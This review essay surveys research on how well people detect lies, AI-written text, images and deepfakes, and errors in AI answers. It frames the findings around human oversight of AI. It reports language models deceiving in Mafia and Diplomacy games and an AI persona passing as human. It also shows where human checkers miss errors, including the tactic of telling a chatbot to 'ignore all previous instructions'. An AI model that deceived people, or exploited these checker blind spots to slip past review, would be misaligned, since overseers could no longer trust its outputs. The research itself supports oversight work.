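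Studies of lies by newer language models don't always use human judges. *Hidden in Plain Text (2026)* had language models play Mafia, a party game in which a hidden minority deceives the rest, and asked another model, GPT-4-Turbo, to identify the two mafia players from the transcripts. It counted everything the mafia players said as a lie, so it tested whether the judge could identify deceivers rather than individual lies. It doesn't show how well people would have done on those transcripts. Some of the sandwiching experiments discussed later include deceptive items, but the Cicero games remain the closest match to the Diplomacy study of human liars, though they lack the most important label.

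### Overruling a lie detector

A checker who cannot spot lies unaided might do better with an automated detector. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a person has the final say. The 373 participants each read ten statements, half of them containing lies, about events such as an operation or a car accident. Alongside each statement they saw a verdict that they believed came from an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that they were right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other. Both the verdict and the participant's answer were positions on a slider from certain lie to certain truth.

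With the weak detector, participants' final judgements had an AUC of 0.57, not reliably different from the detector's own 0.54. With the strong detector, their AUC was much higher, at 0.76, but the detector alone scored 0.90, so participants lost about a third of its advantage over chance.

Participants were especially unwilling to accept the detector's verdict when it called a statement a lie. On a 100-point scale, they moved those verdicts an average of 19 points towards truth, but moved verdicts of truth only 5 points towards lie. The more confident the detector was that a statement was a lie, the further they moved its verdict.

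The slider may explain some of that last effect, because it started in the middle and participants had to drag it further to match a confident verdict. But when the detector called a statement true, its confidence made no difference to how much participants changed its verdict, which suggests that people really did resist confident accusations. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people may believe others by default, dislike calling someone a liar, or overrate their own ability. Consistent with the last reason, participants who thought they were better than the detector tended to change its verdicts more.

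In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues summarise, a lie detector was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it. In work by von Schenk and colleagues, participants who chose to see a detector's predictions were more likely to follow a prediction that a statement was a lie than those who saw the predictions automatically.

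In these experiments, participants would have done better if they had always deferred to the strong detector. Giving a human the final decision can therefore make decisions worse, even if there are other reasons to do it, such as keeping someone responsible. But someone still has to decide whether the detector is good enough to defer to. The participants could see the detector's record, but outside an experiment somebody has to collect that record from cases where the truth is known.

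### Are laboratory lies unfairly hard?

Critics of the laboratory studies object that the lies are trivial and that judges have almost no evidence. A student who lies about a film as part of a study has little to fear from being caught. Judges see a short clip and cannot ask questions or check what the speaker says.

Higher stakes may help less than this suggests. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed. The researchers expected this to affect honest speakers too, because someone anxious about being believed can resemble the popular image of a nervous liar. If so, raising the stakes makes judges more suspicious of everyone without helping them tell who is lying.

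Watching people more closely doesn't help much either. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* reports that decades of work have found no reliable sign of lying in a person's behaviour. It also reports no scientific support for facial "micro-expressions" as indicators of lies, though many commercial courses teach people to look for them. This is mildly encouraging for AI oversight, because someone reading an AI's text loses little by having no face or voice to study.

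The objection is stronger for content and questioning. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 3,653 programs that classify written or transcribed statements, and compared them with earlier reviews of other methods. The programs average 74.4% accuracy. Trained coders who score a statement for features such as its amount of detail reach about 70%. Interviewers who make lying harder to keep up by adding mental demands reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

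The table converts these figures to d-prime and shows how many flags would be correct if only 10% of statements were lies. It assumes that each method except the unaided judges is equally accurate on lies and truths.

| Method | Accuracy with 50% lies | d-prime | Correct flags with 10% lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judges | 54% | 0.20 | 12% |
| Standard interview | 56% | 0.30 | 12% |
| Coding the content | 70% | 1.05 | 21% |
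| Demanding interview | 71% | 1.11 | 21% |
| Automated analysis of text | 74% | 1.31 | 24% |

These large gains in discrimination show that people detect lies poorly partly because they don't use all the information available to them. The overruling study describes another experiment in which untrained judges were right about 54.7% of interview transcripts and experts about 59.4%, while programs trained on features of the text reached 69.4% and 77.3%. The transcripts therefore contained information that the human readers missed. People may be looking for the wrong things. *Why do lie-catchers fail? (2011)* found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent.

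Yet if one statement in ten were a lie, three in four flags would still be false. A higher criterion for flagging would make the flags more reliable but miss more lies. The programs in the meta-analysis handled this trade-off poorly. When 90% of the cases belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

The average of 74.4% may also be too high. Only 12% of the research reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify, and programs scored almost six points higher where researchers had told people to lie but could not check what they said. Programs did about five points worse on a new dataset than when tested on parts of their own dataset. Large language models did no better than older methods. Loconte, Festor and colleagues conclude that the field has reached a ceiling of 70–75% and is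 unlikely to pass it with current methods.

That ceiling applies to judging a statement mainly by its wording. A checker who can compare the statement with the facts is in a different position, and a later study of Diplomacy shows how much this can matter. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector that asks whether a proposal is too good to be true. It uses the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves. Suppose Austria proposes a joint plan to Italy. The detector calculates three quantities:

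Bait = Italy's prospects if both follow the plan − Italy's prospects if only Austria follows it

Switch = Italy's prospects if both follow the plan − Italy's prospects if only Italy follows it

Edge = Austria's prospects if only Italy follows the plan − Austria's prospects if neither does

The bait value is high when the offer is tempting, the switch value is high when Italy would lose heavily by being betrayed, and the edge value is high when Austria would gain by luring Italy into the plan. A small neural network combines these three values with the wording of the message.

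On 1,000 messages from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected, 80 of them lies, the detector caught 24% of the lies and wrongly flagged only one truthful message. Human receivers in the two test games caught a similar share of lies, 20%, but only about 25% of their flags were correct, compared with 95% of the detector's. This comparison is approximate because the detector and the humans judged different sets of messages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, judged the messages poorly even though it was given the board position and Cicero's predicted moves. It flagged 45.5% of the messages, and fewer than 10% of its flags were correct.

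The detector did less well on a larger collection of games between people and Cicero. Reviewers compared each flagged message with the moves that followed and found that 73% of the flags were correct. The detector also needs something definite to check. Of the 61 lies it missed in the first test, 41 contained no proposal that the software could turn into moves.

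## Can people tell AI-made text and images from human-made ones?

The Diplomacy games with Cicero had no labels for the AI's lies. Researchers who ask people whether a person or an AI made something avoid this problem because they know the source of every item. The task differs from oversight, since an AI-written text can be sound, but it also tests whether people can identify individual AI outputs and whether they can estimate how many there are.

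### Early studies found chance accuracy

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested 780 crowdworkers on text from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. Each person read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a human or a machine had written each one. Half the texts were machine-written. People were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3.

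Averaged over the three kinds of text, people called 36% of GPT-3's texts and 35% of the human ones machine-written, so they could not tell the two apart. The figure for human texts is calculated from two others in the paper, the share of machine texts that people caught and the share of all texts that they called human. People also underestimated how many texts were machine-written, putting the share at about 35% when it was half. Many underestimated what a machine could write, including one who said that AI usually has terrible grammar.

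Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new people one of three short trainings. Written advice did little to improve accuracy, while three practice texts with the answers explained raised it to 55%, the only significant improvement. Three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text, raised the share of texts that people called machine-written to 48%, very close to the true share. But these people caught 50% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 45% of the human ones, so they had mostly learned to answer "machine" more often.

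*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written profiles of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither paying people for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether they were right improved their accuracy.

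These people agreed with each other slightly more than chance would produce, so they were not guessing at random. They treated grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although these were more common in human profiles. They treated family stories and the word "I" as signs of a human, although neither indicated who wrote a profile. Some of their cues were valid, such as repetition and nonsense. A separate group marked profiles for those two faults without judging who wrote them, and a simple rule based on their marks correctly told AI profiles from human ones 58.8% of the time. The profiles therefore contained usable evidence, but people also relied on misleading cues that cancelled it out.

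Jakesch and colleagues used these habits to select AI profiles that people would find especially human. People judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles humans had written. They judged about 48% of ordinary AI profiles and 48% of human profiles to be AI-made, so they would have flagged about 48% of any mix of those two kinds.

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed people a human text and an AI text side by side and asked which was human. People chose wrongly 49.9% of the time for reworded encyclopedia paragraphs, 50.1% for persuasive essays and 43.1% for news summaries. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the texts apart, but that is too strong for the summaries, where people were right about 57% of the time. With 1,800 judgements, that would be almost six standard errors above chance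 if the judgements were independent. The AI summaries were also longer on average, at 44 words against 36, which may have helped people identify some of them.

Every pair held one AI-made text and one human-made text, so people had to call exactly half the texts AI-made and could not get the rate wrong. When Zhu and colleagues labelled the texts, people tended to prefer the one labelled "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

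### When the AI seems more human than the humans

An accuracy of 50% can mean that judges are guessing, or that they do well on some items and worse than chance on others. Accuracy reliably below 50% means that judges have noticed a real difference between AI-made and human-made items but mistaken which kind it points to.

Both patterns appear in Turing tests, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*, gave transcripts of earlier tests to 109 students, who read 50 each. Half the hidden partners were human. The students were right 48.6% of the time, and the original interrogators 64.8%. Part of that gap may come from differences between the groups, since the students were on a university course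 and the interrogators were recruited through social media.

The students judged 58.2% of the humans to be human, so their false-alarm rate was 41.8%. Their overall accuracy implies that they correctly identified 39% of the machines, but they identified 85% of the transcripts from ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and only 22% of those from the best version of GPT-4. Their d-prime was about 1.2 for ELIZA and −0.6 for the best GPT-4, and the two nearly cancelled out in the average.

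Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators talk to a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes and then pick the human. This fixes the rate at one AI in two, whereas an interrogator with a single partner might wrongly suspect nearly everyone or nearly no one. The 284 participants played 1,023 games. The share of games in which interrogators picked correctly is also the AUC:

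| AI system | Interrogators picked the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| ELIZA | 77% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instructions | 62% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 27% |

The persona was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With it, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games, whereas without it they correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the AI more often than not. The result with the persona corresponds to an AUC of 0.27, which is as far from chance as 0.73, so interrogators would have been right in 73% of those games if they had reversed every verdict.

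*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested detection software on 557 pairs of these conversations. The original interrogators had correctly identified the AI in 54.6% of them (68.5% without a persona and 39.9% with one). GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, correctly identified it in 89.4%, and the persona made little difference. The conversations therefore contained signs of which partner was the AI, even when people picked the wrong one. But GPTZero scored only 59% on ELIZA, which does not write like a modern language model.

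Interrogators mostly made small talk, and asking about the weather or human experiences was among their least useful tactics. They did best when they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Their verdicts were most accurate when they based them on how the partner handled questions or on whether it didn't know something any AI would know.

People make the same kind of systematic error with pictures. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* describes a challenge in which 11,000 of the blog's readers judged 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI. The average score was 60.6%, and about 40% of people mistook each AI picture for human work. Together, these figures imply that readers called half the pictures AI-made, close to the true 52%.

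That total was good because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The blog had warned readers not to judge by style, but they did. If half the pictures in each style had been AI-made, readers would have called only 25% of the 19th-century pictures AI-made, and 69% of the digital ones. The test also left out easy cases, such as AI images with mangled hands, so people would probably score higher than 60% on ordinary AI art. Professional artists averaged 66%, and five people got 49 of the 50 right, which would almost never happen by luck.

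### People who can tell

The strongest evidence that people can identify AI text comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers first gave five people 60 magazine and news articles, half of them AI-written. Four of the five had little or no experience using language models for writing. The fifth edited AI text every day and classified almost every article correctly. The researchers then recruited four more people with experience like the fifth person's, and all of them did about as well.

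On that first batch, the five experienced readers caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, a d-prime of about 3.2. The other four caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, a d-prime of 0.1, yet they were almost as confident, rating their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 compared with the experienced readers' 4.4. The experienced readers called 48% of the articles AI-written, and the others called 54%. Both figures are close to the true share of 50%, so we can't tell from these totals which group was better at telling AI articles from human ones.

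The experienced readers then judged four more batches, in which the AI articles came from other models or had been rewritten to avoid detection. Across all the batches, their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. No one had trained them or told them which answers were right. Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, and editors and copywriters may have been unusually careful readers before they used AI. Chatting with AI often does not seem to be enough, since Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between how often people used chatbots and how accurate they were.

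Even these readers would wrongly flag a noticeable number of human-written articles if AI text were rare. If one article in ten were AI-written, a reader with their average hit and false-alarm rates would flag 13% of all articles, and 28% of those flags would be wrong.

Many people also do well with images. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that 34% of 15,205 people judged at least nine of their first ten pictures correctly, compared with about 1% expected from coin flips. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people who each judged 20 portraits. Two thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-made, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Older people did worse, especially on phones.

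People did much worse in other image studies. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) also used portraits, but its participants scored barely above chance and improved little over repeated sessions. *Human vs. AI* (2024) cites earlier experiments with accuracies of 49% and 61%. The choice of images explains at least some of this variation. Kim and Kim found that portraits from ChatGPT-4o were harder to identify than those from Google's Imagen 3.

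In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), people's accuracy depended heavily on which AI generator made the image. The study used the kind of photograph people submit in legal disputes, such as a dented car or spoiled food. The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% on the two strongest of six generators. Tan and colleagues call this chance performance, but if these figures are the share of fakes that people caught, that is true only if people also called about half the real photographs fake. Four AI models given the same photographs never labelled a real one fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the two strongest generators.

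People beat software in Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. A deepfake here is a video in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. The researchers used two sets of 1,000 videos, each half fake. One was a standard benchmark drawn from YouTube, and the other showed volunteers doing everyday things at home, which they had filmed on their own devices. For each set, 100 people judged 60 videos apiece:

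| | Benchmark videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average of 95 detectors | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Several people's ratings combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| All detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |

The detectors had been trained on other collections of deepfakes and did not generalize to shaky phone footage. The researchers had also made the home deepfakes with free public tools, so better forgeries might fool more people. But these people could, to some extent, tell which individual videos were fake. Their AUC on the home videos was 0.85, and they were clearly more confident when they were right than when wrong. Combining the ratings of about six people per video removed most of the remaining errors.

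In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices and concluded that people are generally unreliable at telling AI-made from human-made work. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, and only eight of the 34 estimates were clearly above chance (50%). But Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges and ignored how many items each one judged, so a small panel could not count as clearly above chance, however accurate it was. Two people who spotted AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy did not qualify. The review does show that untrained people usually do poorly with text, but it is weak evidence that there are no experts.

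### How much did people call AI?

Some of these studies give enough detail to work out both error rates. The figures below are averages, and those for art and video are approximate. The video figures come from F1 scores.

| Judges and material | True AI share | Called AI | AI items caught | Human or real items flagged | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, GPT-2 text | 50% | 40% | 48% | 32% | 0.4 |
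| Clark and colleagues, GPT-3 text | 50% | 35% | 36% | 35% | 0.0 |
| The same, after practice pairs | 50% | 48% | 50% | 45% | 0.1 |
| Rathi and colleagues, transcripts | 50% | 40% | 39% | 42% | −0.1 |
| Astral Codex Ten, art | 52% | 50% | 60% | 39% | 0.5 |
| Russell and colleagues, inexperienced | 50% | 54% | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues, experienced | 50% | 48% | 93% | 4% | 3.2 |
| Postiglione and colleagues, benchmark videos | 50% | 57% | 81% | 32% | 1.3 |
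| Postiglione and colleagues, home videos | 50% | 50% | 78% | 21% | 1.6 |

In six of the nine rows, the share of items people called AI was within seven percentage points of the true share, while d-prime ranged from 0.1 to 3.2. But every set was split about evenly between AI-made and human-made items, which made the true share easy to match. The three rows where people clearly missed it are more informative, and in all three they said "AI" too rarely. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found a similar tendency with images. One group correctly identified 59.5% of all the images but only 39.6% of the AI-made ones.

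Kim and Kim did not use equal numbers of AI and human-made portraits, but overall accuracy gives only a rough idea of what share people called AI. If two thirds of the portraits were AI-made and people judged 85% correctly, they could have called anywhere from about 52% to 82% of them AI. None of these studies varied the share of AI items to see whether the share people called AI changed with it.

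Warnings can change how often people suspect AI without helping them detect it. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which warning readers about AI authorship lowered their trust in the texts but did not significantly improve detection. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in criterion. The review by Ramos includes an apparent exception: people who knew their conversation partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. That study had only 21 participants. A warning may also be more useful in a live conversation, where people can test their partner, than with a finished text.

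### Do newer models remove the cues?

Readers can fail to tell AI text from human text because the two no longer differ, or because readers miss the differences that remain. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers from people and from two generations of GPT to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. More than 3,800 judges then saw a human answer and an AI answer about the same story. Some had to pick the AI answer and others the human one.

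| | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People picking the AI answer, d-prime | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People picking the human answer, d-prime | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Simple statistical model, accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |

The statistical model used measurable features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. The small decline in its performance shows that GPT-5's answers were somewhat closer to human ones but still easy to distinguish. Human judges' performance fell much further because they had relied on length, and GPT-5, unlike GPT-4, mostly did not write longer answers than people did. The best remaining signs were GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typing errors, but human judges made only modest use of them. As a judge, GPT-5 used them well and reached a d-prime of about 2.

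People also did much worse when Zhao and colleagues asked them to pick out the human answer than when they asked for the AI one, even though each pair contained one of each, so identifying one identifies the other. Frequent chatbot users did better than others at picking out GPT-5's answers, but not at picking out the human ones.

The experienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues used a wider range of cues. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, especially words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed repeated sentence patterns, flawless grammar, safe, unsurprising content, and quoted speakers who all sounded alike. One reader noticed that the invented people in AI articles often had the same few names, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles included someone named Emily or Sarah. Inexperienced readers tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral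 tone, and many believed that humans make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI.

The researchers then tried to remove these cues. They paid the experienced readers to list what they looked for, turned the lists into a guide, and told o1-Pro, an OpenAI model, to write articles that would fool someone using the guide. Four of the five readers still caught between 87% and 100% of these articles. The fifth, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, caught none. That reader had already caught only 17% of the articles o1-Pro wrote without the guide, after catching at least 87% in every earlier batch. The majority vote still worked when one reader's cues failed because each reader relied on different cues.

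These readers' skill also depended on which models they knew. One reader, who had never used Anthropic's model Claude and relied heavily on typical AI words, correctly identified 80% of Claude's articles but mistook 30% of the human articles in that batch for AI writing. o1-Pro is now several generations old, so the same people might do worse with models from late 2026.

AI prose still seems to contain usable cues to its origin. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested leading AI models on 36,427 documents and found that they recognised AI prose about as well as specialised detectors. The models can also quote the passages that led to their verdicts, which might help human readers learn what to look for.

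## Can people tell an AI's correct answers from its wrong ones?

Steyvers and colleagues, whose multiple-choice results came up earlier, measured how well ordinary people can tell an AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Each of their 301 participants saw an AI's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Unlike people in sandwiching experiments, participants could not question the AI, so they had to rely on their own knowledge and any explanation it gave.

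The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, so the researchers used the probability it gave to the option it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

They then compared people's probabilities with the model's. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two match the AI's actual accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones. For the 122 participants who saw ordinary explanations, the discrimination gap was large:

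| AI and questions | AI's accuracy | AUC of people's confidence | AUC of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.59 | 0.78 |

These AUCs correspond to a d-prime of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. People did only a little better than the average judge in the lie-detection experiments, whose AUC was about 0.56. Participants who thought they knew a topic well were not reliably better than the others at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

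The other 179 participants saw explanations of different lengths. They were more confident in an answer when the explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than when it was short (24 to 34 words), and least confident when they saw only a bare statement of about nine words. But the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, so the extra words raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

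Participants also misjudged how often the AI was right. On the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated it, and with GPT-3.5 the probabilities they gave differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because the models probably made more mistakes on them than people would expect from everyday use.

Participants misjudged how often the AI was wrong and could barely tell when it was. Their final answers were still about as accurate as the AI's because they usually agreed with it.

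### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The models' explanations sounded confident even when the models assigned their answers low probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made the explanations too convincing, or that once a model has produced an answer, it generates text that fits it.

As a remedy, they tested explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with these phrases, even though the phrases didn't indicate whether the answer was right. Each question appeared about equally often with each phrase, regardless of the model's confidence.

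The researchers then simulated an AI whose wording matched its confidence. They reused the ratings they had already collected, keeping only those where the phrase happened to fit the model's confidence. Both gaps were narrower in these ratings than with ordinary explanations. But no participant had used an AI whose wording was reliable throughout. People who did might learn to rely on the phrases more, or might stop noticing them.

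Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong helps only if a better one is available, and these participants rarely had one. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. That 39% is well below the AI's overall accuracy, so participants tended to overrule it on questions where it was weaker. They could only replace the AI's answer with their own guess, but an overseer who could send doubtful answers to an expert would gain something from being able to spot them.

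People who know something themselves can gain more. Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people who judged which colour of dot was most common in a moving display, after giving them an AI's answer and confidence. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. In some cases they did better with a less accurate AI whose confidence was more informative. Their formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time always picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, their own or the AI's. An AI that is 75% accurate, with a confidence AUC of 0.60, would raise the person's accuracy to 76%, while one that is 70% accurate, with an AUC of 0.85, would raise it to 81%.

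Better wording can convey a model's confidence more clearly, but it can't make that confidence a better guide to which answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that models' confidence usually separates right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

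### Do explanations inform people or only persuade them?

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and tone of explanations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, varied the kind. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow a science explanation but mostly could not solve the problems, which came from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and d-prime here is calculated from the acceptance rates:

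| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 57% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 59% | 0.39 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 66% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 57% | 0.54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 65% | 0.57 |

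In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the model's full reasoning could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read arguments for and against, as measured by d-prime, but they were readier to accept any answer. The figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved this ability and that the other explanations merely persuaded. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the arguments for and against are still the better choice, because people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

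The differences may also be due to chance. Each group made about 200 judgements, and the gap between the worst group's accuracy (54%) and the best groups' (60%) is only about 1.3 standard errors.

The share of answers a group accepted again did not show how well it could tell correct answers from wrong ones, since the first and fourth groups both accepted 57%. Half of the answers were correct, and all five groups accepted more than half.

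People's own knowledge seems to have mattered more than the explanation. With no explanation, people who said they immediately knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. The first group had written down their own answers before seeing the AI's, so they could compare the two.

### Checkers with expert knowledge

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, gave experts the same advantage. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first watched and scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points from the originals. They told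 the experts beforehand that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were about right:

d-prime = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

The experts' graded agreement ratings gave an AUC of 0.77, which implies nearly the same d-prime. This d-prime is about three times that of the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study. About 25% of the scores in this comparison were planted errors, and the experts disagreed with 18% of the scores, so they also trusted the scores somewhat too much.

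The two studies differ in more than expertise. The people who judged GPT-3.5 had to work from its own account of why it was right, whereas the teaching experts had already formed a view of each video. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than the AI's natural mistakes, because Dong and colleagues left out any that viewers could not verify from the video. The experts caught 55% of the errors of four points but only 29% of the errors of two points. They could also miss mistakes in the videos themselves. In a video on cell division, the narrator put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI identified the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

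Missing a planted error did little damage here, because the experts kept most of their original scores. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Only about one in six of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the wrong score. A checker who hasn't worked out an answer beforehand has no original answer to keep, and few people who check AI outputs have time to do every task themselves first.

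Programmers do less well when they check code for the first time. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to review assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Assertions are lines of code that test whether a program's output is correct. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d-prime of about 0.6. They called 38% of the assertions incorrect, although about half were. With the same d-prime but no leaning towards either "correct" or "incorrect", they would have recognised about 62% of each kind, so much of the gap may come from their readiness to accept assertions.

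Programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better. Adding a comment that explained an assertion did not help on average. Programmers were more confident when a comment left out part of what the assertion did than when there was no comment.

One task in the study required a program to list the items that two lists have in common. The incorrect assertion looked sensible but failed if an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of programmers who saw it called it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. To reject an assertion, a programmer often has to think of a case that breaks it. Programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they missed.

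### Doctors and plausible citations

Doctors can also compare an AI's answer with their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then saw answers from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

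When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they were not simply deferring to it. The counts in the paper imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians' accuracy was about five points lower than if they had always accepted its answer. People who overruled a strong lie detector in the earlier experiment also lost accuracy.

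The physicians relied heavily on the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's answer when it was right | Switched away from their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Citations were a reasonable cue to whether an answer was correct. When most of the physicians rating a question thought the citation supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But once physicians thought a citation supported the answer, they accepted wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. There were few wrong answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a cue that is usually right can improve a checker's average accuracy while leaving them likely to miss errors when the evidence looks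 convincing.

### Some errors are much harder to notice

Most of the faults in these experiments were visible on the page. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page is wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians who reviewed medical notes without the source document caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing premises in an AI's reasoning were harder for both people and AI checkers to spot than contradictions or fabrications.

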